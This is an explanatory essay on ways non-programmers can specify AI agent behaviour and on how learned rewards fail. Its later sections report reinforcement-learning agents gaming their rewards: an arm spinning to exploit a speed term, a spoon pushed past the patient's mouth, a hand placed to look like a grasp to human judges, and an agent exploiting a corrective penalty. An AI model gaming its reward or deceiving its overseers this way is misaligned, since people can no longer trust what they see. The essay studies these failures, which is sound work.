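Besides playing and ranking episodes, a person can specify behaviour without code by assembling a program from ready-made blocks, naming a goal and leaving the steps to the software, or typing what she wants in plain English. She doesn't have to play the game to use these methods, but she does have to express what she wants in words or symbols.

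### Four ways to program a household robot

In *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, Ayalew, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 409 people to program a simulated robot by dragging blocks together on a screen. The robot could move between four rooms, sense what was in the same room, and pick things up and put them down. About a third of the participants had some programming experience, and 7.6% had some experience with reinforcement learning.

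Each participant used one of four methods:

- **Steps:** a list of actions in order, with loops and conditions.
- **Rules:** "if this happens, do that", as in smart-home apps.
- **Goals, states and actions:** the goals, plus every action the robot may try and every condition it should check.
- **Goals alone:** only the goals. The software includes all the possible states and actions itself.

In the two methods with goals, participants gave each goal a high, medium or low priority, because the researchers expected them to struggle with numbers. The software converted the priorities into rewards of 5, 3 and 1 and worked out a policy. The simulated home was so small that this typically took less than a tenth of a second.

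After a tutorial, each person attempted three of ten tasks, such as taking coffee to someone in an unknown room. Before submitting a program, they could run it and watch the robot. If a task had a random starting arrangement, the program had to work in all five test runs to count as correct.

| Method | Correct programs | Average time per task | Average number of blocks | Usability score (out of 100) |
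|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 72% | 4.8 minutes | 6.2 | 68 |
| Rules | 68% | 4.3 minutes | 10.2 | 69 |
| Goals, states and actions | 51% | 5.3 minutes | 8.7 | 54 |
| Goals alone | 60% | 5.3 minutes | 2.8 | 62 |

People who had to specify states and actions as well as goals did worse than every other group. Among those who submitted a wrong program, 49% had left out a state or action that the robot needed. Zhao, Littman and colleagues had worried about such omissions when they proposed their menu-based interface.

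Goals alone did better, and Ayalew and colleagues call the method a viable alternative to the more familiar steps and rules. Its programs were by far the shortest, but its usability score and completion time did not differ significantly from those of the other two methods. People who wrote steps were also significantly more likely to produce a correct program (p = 0.010).

The mistakes show where stating a goal is hard. According to the study's *Supplementary Material*, 46% of the people who submitted wrong goals-only programs had overlooked a possible situation, such as by handling the mail but not the coffee. Another 34% had listed each step as a goal instead of the final result. A robot that earns a reward for holding the coffee may have no reason to put it down. In 20% of cases, the participant had misunderstood what the robot could sense. The robot could not see the porch from another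 room, so to have the mail cleared off the porch, a person had to make the goal that the robot was on the porch and saw no mail there.

Goals were most useful when a task had many possible starting arrangements. If a toy might be in any room, the goal "I am in the playroom and a toy is here" covers every case, while a list of steps has to include checking each room. The paper reports that goals alone did better than rules on this task (p = 0.015), although the supplement does not include the task among those with significant differences. On the porch task, goals alone did significantly worse than both steps and rules.

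The study shows that many people can state a goal when there is a block for every situation they need to mention. The robot already knew how to carry a cup, and no block described how smoothly to carry it. Nobody demonstrated a task or ranked any attempts, so the results cannot show whether either method would have worked better than stating goals (60%) or writing steps (72%).

### Visual blocks for game makers

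*Modular Reinforcement Learning Framework for Learners and Educators* (Versaw, Schultz and colleagues, 2021) presents EasyGameRL, which applies visual programming to games made with the Unreal Engine, a widely used set of development tools. EasyGameRL is designed for students, designers and casual users. A user can add a learning agent to a side-scrolling game by connecting 12 boxes on the screen, a task that took a programmer about 400 lines of code.

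The boxes replace the code for the learning algorithm, but the user still has to define the reward, choose the features the agent observes and match each of the agent's outputs to an action in the game. In the side-scroller, the agent earned a reward for moving right and staying alive. Ayalew and colleagues' participants often failed at specifying states and actions, even with ready-made blocks. Versaw and colleagues had not yet tested their tool with users.

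### From a sentence to a reward

Typing a description also removes the need for blocks. The instructions in *MLREF* (2026) are typical of those used to get a reward function from a language model. They describe the task, tell the model to act as a reward engineer, and ask it for a function that uses variables from the game or simulator. The user does not see this code, but someone must first make those variables available.

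The first version of a reward usually needs revision. In Eureka, a system from 2024, the language model writes a reward, an agent trains on it, and the model revises the code using a summary of the training. CARD, a more recent system, avoids training an agent for every revision by using feedback on recorded episodes, according to the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such systems often need either human feedback or a long search, and proposes splitting the task into short, simple parts with a reward for each.

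A computer can check whether the code runs, but not whether it matches what the user meant. Suppose the user types "land gently". The model could penalise speed throughout the descent, which produces a slow, floating approach, or penalise only the speed at touchdown, which allows a fast drop with late braking. Both readings are reasonable. She may not know which she wants until she sees the two landings, and then she can choose in seconds.

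### Letting a model do the judging

A vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, could choose the better episode for the user. RL-VLM-F gives such a model a description of the task and the last frame of each of two episodes to get a choice between them. The model can't compare how the robot moved, because the input includes only one frame from each episode.

*Robometer* (2026) describes a model trained to compare whole videos. On pairs of robot videos that differed in quality, its average accuracy was 27% higher than that of RL-VLM-F using GPT-5-mini. Small models can be much less reliable. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, their answers were better than chance on most tasks but close to chance on some. On four robot-arm tasks, they chose the second image at least 80% of the time, which suggests that image order may have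 influenced their answers.

Other results are more encouraging. In *Open-UniMo* (2026), a model's judgements of which programs generate the best human movement agreed strongly with people's. But the test compared win rates over many examples, so random mistakes about single clips would mostly cancel out. *R2S-Eval* (2026) also combines a model's judgements of pairs of videos, using the Bradley-Terry formula to rank robot policies.

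A model's judgments may match most people's but not a particular user's. If a designer wants an enemy that hesitates before it attacks, the model may score the hesitation as poor play. She would then have to describe the hesitation in the prompt, so she would still need to find the words for what she wants.

### Rank-Then-Act

*Rank-Then-Act* (Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues, 2026) gets a ranking from the order of the frames in a video of an expert, without asking a person to rank anything or describe good play in detail. Like D-REX, which ranks episodes by how much noise they contain, the method assumes that the demonstrator is good.

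The software leaves the first frame of a clip in place, shuffles the rest and uses a vision-language model to estimate the progress shown in each one. During training, the model's score is higher the closer its answer is to the true order. Shuffling prevents the model from simply rating later frames higher, so it has to learn what progress looks like.

The software then uses the trained model to teach an agent. Every 15 steps, it shuffles the agent's most recent frames and asks the model to order them. The agent's only reward is the Spearman correlation between the model's order and the real one:

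ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

n is the number of frames the model orders, and d is the difference between a frame's guessed and true positions. With four frames, a perfect match gives a reward of 1. If the model swaps the last two frames, Σd² is 2 and the reward is 0.8. If the agent has been undoing its own progress, the model may order the frames exactly backwards, which makes Σd² 20 and the reward −1.

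The researchers tested this on two Game Boy games. In the puzzle game *Catrap*, agents trained with the new method completed level 2 in all tests, level 4 in 72% and level 6 in 32%. Agents rewarded only for completing the level did so in 50%, 7% and 20% of tests. In the first level of a *Kirby* game, which takes much longer, the new method succeeded in 7% of tests, compared with 40% for the simple reward.

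The expert video can show something other than the game the agent plays. When the researchers trained the model on videos of a simulated robot arm, the *Catrap* agents completed the three levels in 100%, 87% and 53% of tests. These averages come from only three to five training runs and vary widely, but they suggest that the model learned something general about progress.

The method has its own problems. On some robot tasks, the model gave high scores to attempts that looked plausible but failed. When it saw only a few frames at a time, it could also keep rewarding back-and-forth movement. Users also cannot ask for the level to be played differently. A user who plays badly can use a stranger's video, but the agent then learns that player's idea of progress.

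### Speaking while steering

Words can also explain a physical correction. Suppose a self-driving car passes too close to a traffic cone. The passenger turns the wheel, which takes the car away from the cone but through a puddle. The software could infer from the movement alone that she prefers to drive through puddles. If she also says "stay away from the cones", it is clear that she turned to avoid the cone.

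QuickLAP, by Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combines the two signals. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the distances to cones and puddles. One language model picks out the features that the person's words refer to. Another estimates how much each weight should change and how clearly she expressed this. The software then changes the weight of each feature by

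change = (σ² × ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

ΔΦ is how much her steering changed the feature, and μ is the change her words suggest. σ² is large when her words are vague, and Λ is large for features she did not refer to.

Suppose the steering raises both the cone feature and the puddle feature by 1. A method that uses only the steering might raise both weights by 1. Her clear instruction about cones might give μ = 2, σ² = 0.1 and Λ = 1 for the cone, so its weight rises by 1.91. For the puddle, with μ = 0, σ² = 10 and Λ = 100, the weight rises by only 0.01. If she had just shouted "watch out!", the software might apply μ = 0.5, σ² = 10 and Λ = 1 to both features. Both weights would rise by 0.95, almost the same as with steering alone.

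Abi Nader and colleagues tested this with 15 non-experts, who corrected a simulated car with a real steering wheel. QuickLAP learned a significantly more accurate reward than steering alone (p = 0.040) or a version that left the steering out of the final calculation (p = 0.015). Participants preferred QuickLAP to both and found it easier to understand than steering alone, but not significantly easier to use.

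In an earlier test with 12 experts and a robot arm, the version based on language did about as well as the full method. The non-experts often spoke less directly, saying things like "move to the right lane", which did not correspond to any of the software's features. One person said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle. A second signal helped in such cases.

The test did not show how well words work alone, because even the language version gave its language models information about what the steering had done. Participants also had to reproduce driving that the researchers had shown them, using features the researchers had chosen. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) relaxes the restriction on features by letting typed corrections change them. The system learned the intended rewards from corrections by a group that included five robot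 novices, though experts supplied the demonstrations for the real robot.

### Words against comparisons

*Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) compares language feedback with choosing between clips. Ten people from varied backgrounds taught a robot arm to take a spoon from a hook without passing over a pan. In one method, they watched two clips and picked the better one, and in the other, they watched one clip and typed a correction, such as "move farther from the stove".

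The software treats a correction as a comparison between the clip and an imagined version with the requested change. It also infers that this change matters more to the user than others she could have asked for. A one-sentence correction therefore provides several comparisons and shows which aspect of the movement they concern.

| Measure | Typed corrections | Choosing between clips |
|---|---|---|
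| Participants who found it time-efficient | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Participants who found it adaptable | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Participants who found it convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Participants took 11.3% less time per question with typed corrections, even counting the time spent typing. Over 20 questions, they also rated the movements learned from language significantly higher (p < 0.05).

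This is good evidence for using words, but the task favoured this method. The researchers had already trained the software on 321 recordings and 496 sentences about speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon. They told participants to get the spoon and avoid the pan, leaving only the speed to personal taste. They also chose the clips at random instead of selecting informative ones, which put the comparisons at a disadvantage.

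### Words against demonstrations

Two experiments compared telling with showing when both teacher and learner were people. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) tested 164 pairs of teachers and learners. The learner had eight seconds to collect coloured shapes worth different numbers of points. The teacher, who knew the values, then either sent a message or demonstrated by playing the same level. When teachers could see the colours and shapes, the two methods worked equally well, and learners averaged 100 points after messages and 98 after demonstrations. When teachers could see only the values, learners still averaged 105 after demonstrations but only 59 after messages, the same as with no teaching.

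In a larger study with the same title, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) varied the difficulty of the rule. Language and demonstration could both teach a simple rule such as "triangles are good". Language worked much better for a more complex rule, such as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", because learners who only saw demonstrations tended to settle on a rule that was too simple. Again, language lost its advantage when teachers could not see the features. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) found a similar pattern with software as both teacher and learner, with demonstration better for easy tasks and language better for hard ones.

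Colours and shapes have names that everybody knows. A designer who can play in the right style but struggles to describe it is more like the teachers who saw only the values, for whom showing worked better. The comparison is loose, though, because none of these experiments involved teaching a style of movement.

### Which tasks suit which method

Stating a goal works well when the result can be named and the task can start from many different situations, provided that the agent already has the skills it needs. Listing steps works well for a fixed routine. The evidence favours using words to adjust behaviour along a familiar dimension, such as faster, higher or farther away, even when the adjustment is a matter of style. Words also work well for rules with exceptions, and people can use them even if they can't demonstrate the task, for example because they crash on every flight.

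A sentence can also clarify an ambiguous ranking. If the better of two landings was both slower and more upright, the ranking does not show which difference mattered, but the user can explain by writing "I don't care about the tilt."

The case for showing or ranking examples is strongest when a user recognises what she wants but cannot name it, or can name it but not the amount. A user who writes "brake later" has not said how much later. If she ranks five landings with different braking heights, the software can estimate the height she likes best. Christiano and colleagues taught the simulated backflip by comparing clips, which shows that judgements alone can specify a complicated movement. But no study described here had lay users teach the same style both in words and by ranking, so the advantage for timing and taste is plausible but has not been measured.

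She can combine methods. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths suggest starting with a demonstration to convey the general behaviour and then correcting the details in words. For the lander, she could type a description, let a language model write the first reward, and then rank the resulting flights.

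## What expertise is still needed, and what can go wrong unnoticed?

Even if the user writes no code, somebody has to set up the software that learns from her ranking. In the experiments, specialists decided beforehand which inputs the reward network received, how to divide the episodes and how long to train. The user of a finished tool does not know about these decisions, but some of them limit what the software can learn from her ranking.

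### Decisions made before anyone ranks

When testing T-REX in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, the researchers hid the score, the number of lives and, in some games, other parts of the display. They covered the sector number and the count of remaining enemies in Beam Rider, the part of the dashboard showing the car's race position in Enduro, the power level and inventory in Hero, and the number of divers found and the oxygen meter in Seaquest.

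Covering a display can also hide something the user cares about. In Seaquest, the submarine can run out of oxygen. If the oxygen meter is covered, the reward network receives the same input for two screens that differ only in the remaining oxygen. Even if a user ranked every episode in which the submarine ran out of oxygen last, the reward could not respond to a falling oxygen level. Christiano and colleagues left the meter visible, and OpenAI's summary of their work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that the agent learned to value oxygen.

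For Enduro, the researchers had to replace the short segments with whole episodes, and they also trained the reward network for a third as many steps. They knew from the game score that the short segments had failed. A user would see a car that never overtakes, and would have no reason to suspect that the segments were too short.

For the walking robots in T-REX, Brown and colleagues added a penalty on effort to the learned reward. They call this a standard safety assumption in robotics, and checked that the penalty alone does not make a robot walk. Christiano and colleagues removed the same penalty from their robot tasks because a person watching a video cannot see how hard the joints are working. Both choices are reasonable, but a user who wants a powerful jump would not know that T-REX penalises the effort it takes.

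Another hidden setting concerns the user's own mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the comparison. This changes the Bradley-Terry probability P to

P′ = 0.9P + 0.05

In the driving game, a wrong answer about the obvious pair A and C pulled on the rewards with a strength of 0.982. This change reduces that to about 0.24. T-REX does not include the change, so the same mistake would affect the rewards about four times as strongly.

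| Decision | Choice in T-REX | When a tool could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What the reward can see | Screen without score, lives and some other displays | Once per game, unless the user cares about something hidden |
| Length of segments | 50 to 100 observations, or whole episodes for Enduro | Again for behaviours that take longer to judge |
| Network and learning settings | One image network per game, five smaller networks per robot | Once per game or robot |
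| Extra terms in the reward | Effort penalty for robots | Once per robot, unless the behaviour needs great effort |
| Length of the agent's training | 50 million frames per Atari game | Again for each behaviour |

Some evidence suggests that a tool's technical settings can be chosen in advance. Christiano and colleagues taught the backflip and their two other new behaviours with the same settings as the standard tasks. The reward's inputs are harder to choose in advance, because they depend on what the user wants. For example, Lunar Lander's eight numbers do not include fuel. If a user ranks flights by how little fuel they burn, a reward based only on those numbers has to use a stand-in, such as how slowly the lander changes speed.

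### Rewards that predict the ranking and fail anyway

Specialists have a standard way to check a learned reward: they set aside some comparisons, fit the reward to the rest, and count how many of the unseen ones it predicts correctly. In *reward misidentification*, a reward passes this check but training on it produces bad behaviour. This usually happens because the reward is based on something that merely accompanied success. In the driving game, for example, the reward gave credit for being on the road but not for reaching the finish.

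*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, by Tien, He and colleagues, reports the main experiments. The researchers took a simulated robot that could already do its task and made it act randomly to varying degrees, producing 324 episodes that ranged from excellent to very poor. They used the true reward to compare every pair of episodes, 52,326 pairs in all. They then fitted a reward to these comparisons, trained an agent on it, and compared that agent with one trained on the true reward.

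| Task | Unseen comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching a target with a two-jointed arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching a patient's itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In Lunar Lander, the learned reward predicted 94.3% of the unseen comparisons. But the agent trained on it averaged a return of −747, compared with 179 for the agent trained on the true reward.

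The feeding robot shows how this happens. The spoon's position can be written as a number of centimetres along a line through the patient's mouth, where −30 is 30 centimetres in front of the mouth and 0 is at the mouth. In nearly all the episodes, the spoon approached from the front, where "a higher number is better" and "a number closer to 0 is better" give the same ranking. The rules differ only once the spoon goes past the mouth. At 10 centimetres past it, the first rule gives a score of 10 and the second gives −10. The software had learned something like the first rule, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

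The two-jointed arm folded up and spun. In the ranked episodes, faster movement was associated with slightly better results, so the reward included a small positive weight on speed. This weight had little effect at ordinary speeds, but the agent could spin so fast that the speed term outweighed the rest of the reward.

More data did not fix this. With 780 comparisons, the arm touched the target in 4% of attempts, and with 52,326 it did so in 10%, but its average true return fell from −13 to −43. When a simulated human judge mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs, mostly close ones, the agents did far worse, even though the reward predicted unseen comparisons at least as well as one fitted to perfect labels. In one case, a reward that correctly predicted 99.5% of the comparisons set aside during fitting led to worse behaviour than one that predicted 98.5%. A tool that stops fitting when this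 percentage levels off therefore cannot guarantee a good reward.

Missing information had the largest effect. In a separate feeding test, the robot succeeded in 97% of attempts when the reward network could observe the food, and in 4% when it could not. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the contents on the way. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the learned reward, rather than the agent, needed this information. For the itch-scratching task, the researchers had to add an input indicating whether the robot had just made a proper scratch. Writing such an input is the sort of programming that ranking is meant to avoid.

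Simple goals are safer. The two-legged runner's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, and the reward the software learned was roughly right after 7,140 comparisons.

### When the behaviour looks right

Some faults are harder to notice than a spinning arm because they appear only when the scene changes. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) created one in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, where a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training comparisons for picking up a cube, the larger one was always red, so "choose the red cube" explained every answer as well as "choose the larger cube".

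The researchers then swapped the colours. Before the swap, a reward learned from camera images correctly predicted 83% of the comparisons for picking up a cube. Afterwards, it correctly predicted 17%. For pulling a cube, its accuracy fell from 100% to 5%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the reward now favoured the wrong cube in most comparisons. A user who had only watched the robot with large red cubes would not have noticed the problem.

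### What a video leaves out

Users sometimes misjudge an episode because of what the camera shows. In an experiment that OpenAI describes, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp. The people judging the clips approved, so the software raised the reward for this position. Further rankings from the same camera would only have confirmed the mistake.

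The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that the judges could estimate depth. A tool could instead show each attempt from a second angle, though the user would then have more to watch. Either fix requires someone to realise that depth is the problem, and a viewer who wrongly believes she is seeing a grasp has no reason to ask for another camera.

Force is even harder to see in a replay, where the care robot that pressed painfully hard on a patient's arm might look gentle. Short clips also hide what comes before and after. Christiano and colleagues told their judges to consider only what they saw in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. That makes answers more consistent, but judges can then prefer a fast, confident approach to a careful one, even if the fast one leads to a crash a second after the clip ends.

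### What people infer from watching

Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, studied how people interpret a learning agent when they can only watch it. They interviewed nine people, then surveyed 34 others online about two simulated robots. One robot cleaned a room without breaking vases, and the other pushed a box of medicine across a table. Each participant saw clips from the beginning, middle and end of training.

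Participants were good at judging progress. Their estimates of how much each robot had learned rose over time, and they noticed that the cleaning robot learned faster at first and the other robot learned faster later, which matched the robots' rewards. Their explanations were less reliable. In the interviews, one inferred goal was to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although the reward did not include safety. Others credited the agents with memorising tiles, following systems and working out plans.

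A user who checks a trained lander by watching it may see it come down slowly and conclude that it has learned to be careful, when the reward just happens to favour long flights. However, the study did not test whether people can spot a faulty reward, because both robots learned their tasks from suitable rewards. The online participants had also read a description of the goals and rewards beforehand. Someone using a ranking tool would have no such description of a learned reward.

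In the interviews, people who saw the training in short clips made about three times as many observations as those who watched full-length videos of it, a finding that could help the designers of such tools.

### Showing the user what the reward has learned

If watching the agent is not enough, the software could show the reward itself. Brown and colleagues mapped which parts of the screen affected T-REX's learned reward by covering small patches and measuring how much the reward changed. The Pong map did not reveal that the reward favoured endless rallies. It looks reassuring because the reward depended mainly on the ball and partly on the paddles, but such a map does not show which events in those areas raise the reward. The researchers also found it hard to interpret the screen given the highest reward in Hero and the one given the lowest in Q*bert.

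Tien and colleagues used a more detailed chart that shows whether increasing each input would raise or lower the reward. The charts revealed the reward for spinning and the mistake about the spoon. A person reading one has to know what each input means and which direction is correct.

OpenAI's videos use a simpler tool, a bar beside the game that shows the software's prediction of how much a person would approve of the agent's behaviour. A lay user could watch for moments when the bar is high but she disapproves. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) shows an episode next to an altered version, so that the difference in reward reveals which behaviour the software scores highly. The paper concludes that these pairs are informative but do not give a perfect understanding of the reward, and it leaves tests with people for later.

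Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, argue that people teach better when they can see the gaps in what a robot has understood. They propose an experiment to compare ways of showing this, but do not report results.

The best evidence that such help works comes from software that states in words what it is uncertain about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone who shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and it passes a laptop at varying distances. Her demonstrations don't show whether she doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it, so the robot tells her that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with a real robot arm, people who received such explanations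 gave more informative demonstrations than people who received no guidance or only watched the robot's behaviour. But the software can only ask about features on its list, so it will never mention the colour of the cubes if nobody listed colour.

### Playing episodes that break a coincidence

A user can prevent some of these faults by choosing episodes that separate the goal from whatever usually comes with it. For the feeding robot, she would include an attempt in which the spoon goes too far and rank it near the bottom. A wide range of quality is not enough, since Tien and colleagues used episodes that ran from expert to random play and still saw failures.

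*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) presents six small grid games built around such coincidences. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. If every good episode goes straight to the goal and stops there, still water predicts success, and an agent may learn to stand still anywhere. A user could rule this out by playing one episode in which she stops halfway and ranking it low.

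The extra episode takes about a minute. Thinking of it is difficult because she has to notice an incidental feature that all her good episodes share. It may help to ask what those episodes have in common besides the behaviour she wants.

Hwang and colleagues' results suggest how much such variety helps. They trained rewards on several tasks at once, with the larger cube red in some tasks and blue in others. The table shows how many comparisons the reward predicted correctly in the task of picking up a cube after the colours were swapped.

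| Training from camera images | Comparisons only | Comparisons with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks | 17% | 71% |
| Four tasks | 53% | 96% |

Going from two tasks to four helped even without reasons, although it also doubled the number of comparisons.

### Giving a reason

The right-hand column comes from adding a short reason to each comparison, in this case that the cube is larger. Suppose the software describes each attempt by two numbers, the size and the redness of the chosen cube, and the better attempt is (2, 1) and the worse one is (1, 0). With weights w₁ and w₂, the difference in reward is w₁ + w₂, so either weight could explain the answer. Given the reason, the software has to explain the answer by size and make the rest of the reward equal for both attempts. The rest differs by w₂, so w₂ has to be 0. The actual method does this with longer lists of numbers, which a neural network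 computes from the episode and a language model computes from the reason.

Typing a reason for every comparison would be tedious, but giving reasons for only some of them can work nearly as well. In a version of the test that used the cubes' measurements instead of images, the reward correctly predicted 82% of the comparisons for picking up a cube when every comparison had a reason, and 78% when only a quarter did. Without reasons, it predicted 54% after training on this task alone. However, software that knew the correct reasons supplied all of them. A user who has not noticed that size and colour always go together might give the wrong reason, such as "I like the red one".

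### Changing the scene

Trial runs in new situations can expose a coincidence that nobody suspected. The user might change the background, start the agent from the other side, or let it run for longer than any episode she played. The colour swap is one such test, and she can see that the robot has picked up the wrong cube without knowing any machine learning. But she needs time to watch the results and a way to edit the scene, which a programmer has to provide for each game or robot.

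*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes how software can learn a user's preferences from the changes she makes to the environment. Suppose a robot arm passes over a laptop with a cup beside it. If the user pushes the arm away, it moves away from both objects, and the software cannot determine which one prompted the correction. If she leaves the arm's path unchanged and slides the laptop out from under it, the software can attribute the correction to the laptop.

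In a simulated test, none of the models learned from corrections to the robot's arm that the laptop was the reason for them. One of the new models learned a reward close to the correct one from edits to the scene, while two others marked too wide an area as forbidden. The researchers made all the edits themselves and have not yet studied how people would choose between moving the robot and moving the scene. They also entered each object's type and properties by hand.

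### Letting several rewards disagree

Fitting several reward networks, as Christiano and colleagues did, lets the software look for doubtful cases. If one network has learned that a higher number is better for the spoon and another that a number closer to 0 is better, they agree on every ranked episode but score attempts in opposite ways once the spoon passes the mouth. The software can then stop and show the user that attempt. She has to make only a few extra judgements, though the software needs more computing time. But if all the networks learn the same shortcut from the same episodes, they will agree on the wrong answer and this check will not catch it.

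The evidence for this remedy is mixed. Chen and colleagues used a network that keeps a range of possible values for each of its weights, so the software can draw many different rewards from it. Asking about the most informative pairs was often no better than the ordinary method. Their method picks the most informative episode and has the user place it in a complete ranking. Its average return was higher than the ordinary method's in all six games, though the difference was negligible in one. In a game where the agent has to avoid lava, for example, it averaged 17.7 against 8.7. With only five runs per game, the statistical evidence is modest. Placing a new episode among 15 others takes about four comparisons if the user makes no mistakes, and the researchers warn that mistakes could be a problem.

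### Ranking again, and checking the scores

Renewed ranking worked for Ibarz and colleagues in Atari, where judges could mark down an exploit once it became common, but it is less dependable than that result suggests. Tien and colleagues ran 50 rounds of training, each time sampling ten new episodes and comparing them with all the earlier ones. Each round added at least 445 simulated comparisons, many more than a person would want to make. The agents still behaved badly, even though the reward predicted comparisons well. The researchers call this test preliminary. They also tried penalising the agent for straying from the kinds of situations in the ranked episodes, which would have required no extra work from the user, but the agent exploited the penalty too and did even worse.

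Before ranking again, a user would want to know whether the reward is at fault. Tien and colleagues tested this by comparing the learned return of the badly trained agent with that of a good one, and their test could become a check that a lay user can run. For the two-jointed arm, the spinning agent got 45.0 and the good agent 3.4, so the reward was at fault for scoring spinning higher. For the two-legged runner with the most data, the poor agent got 191 and the good one 816, so the reward was right and the agent had failed to learn from it.

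A tool could show the agent's latest attempt beside the user's best example, with the software's score under each. Suppose she prefers her own example. If the agent's attempt scores higher, the reward is wrong, and this pair is useful to add to the ranking. If her example scores higher, more ranking will probably not help, and the agent needs longer or different training, which may require a specialist. The check takes two replays, but both episodes should be the same length, because a longer one can collect a higher total without being any better.
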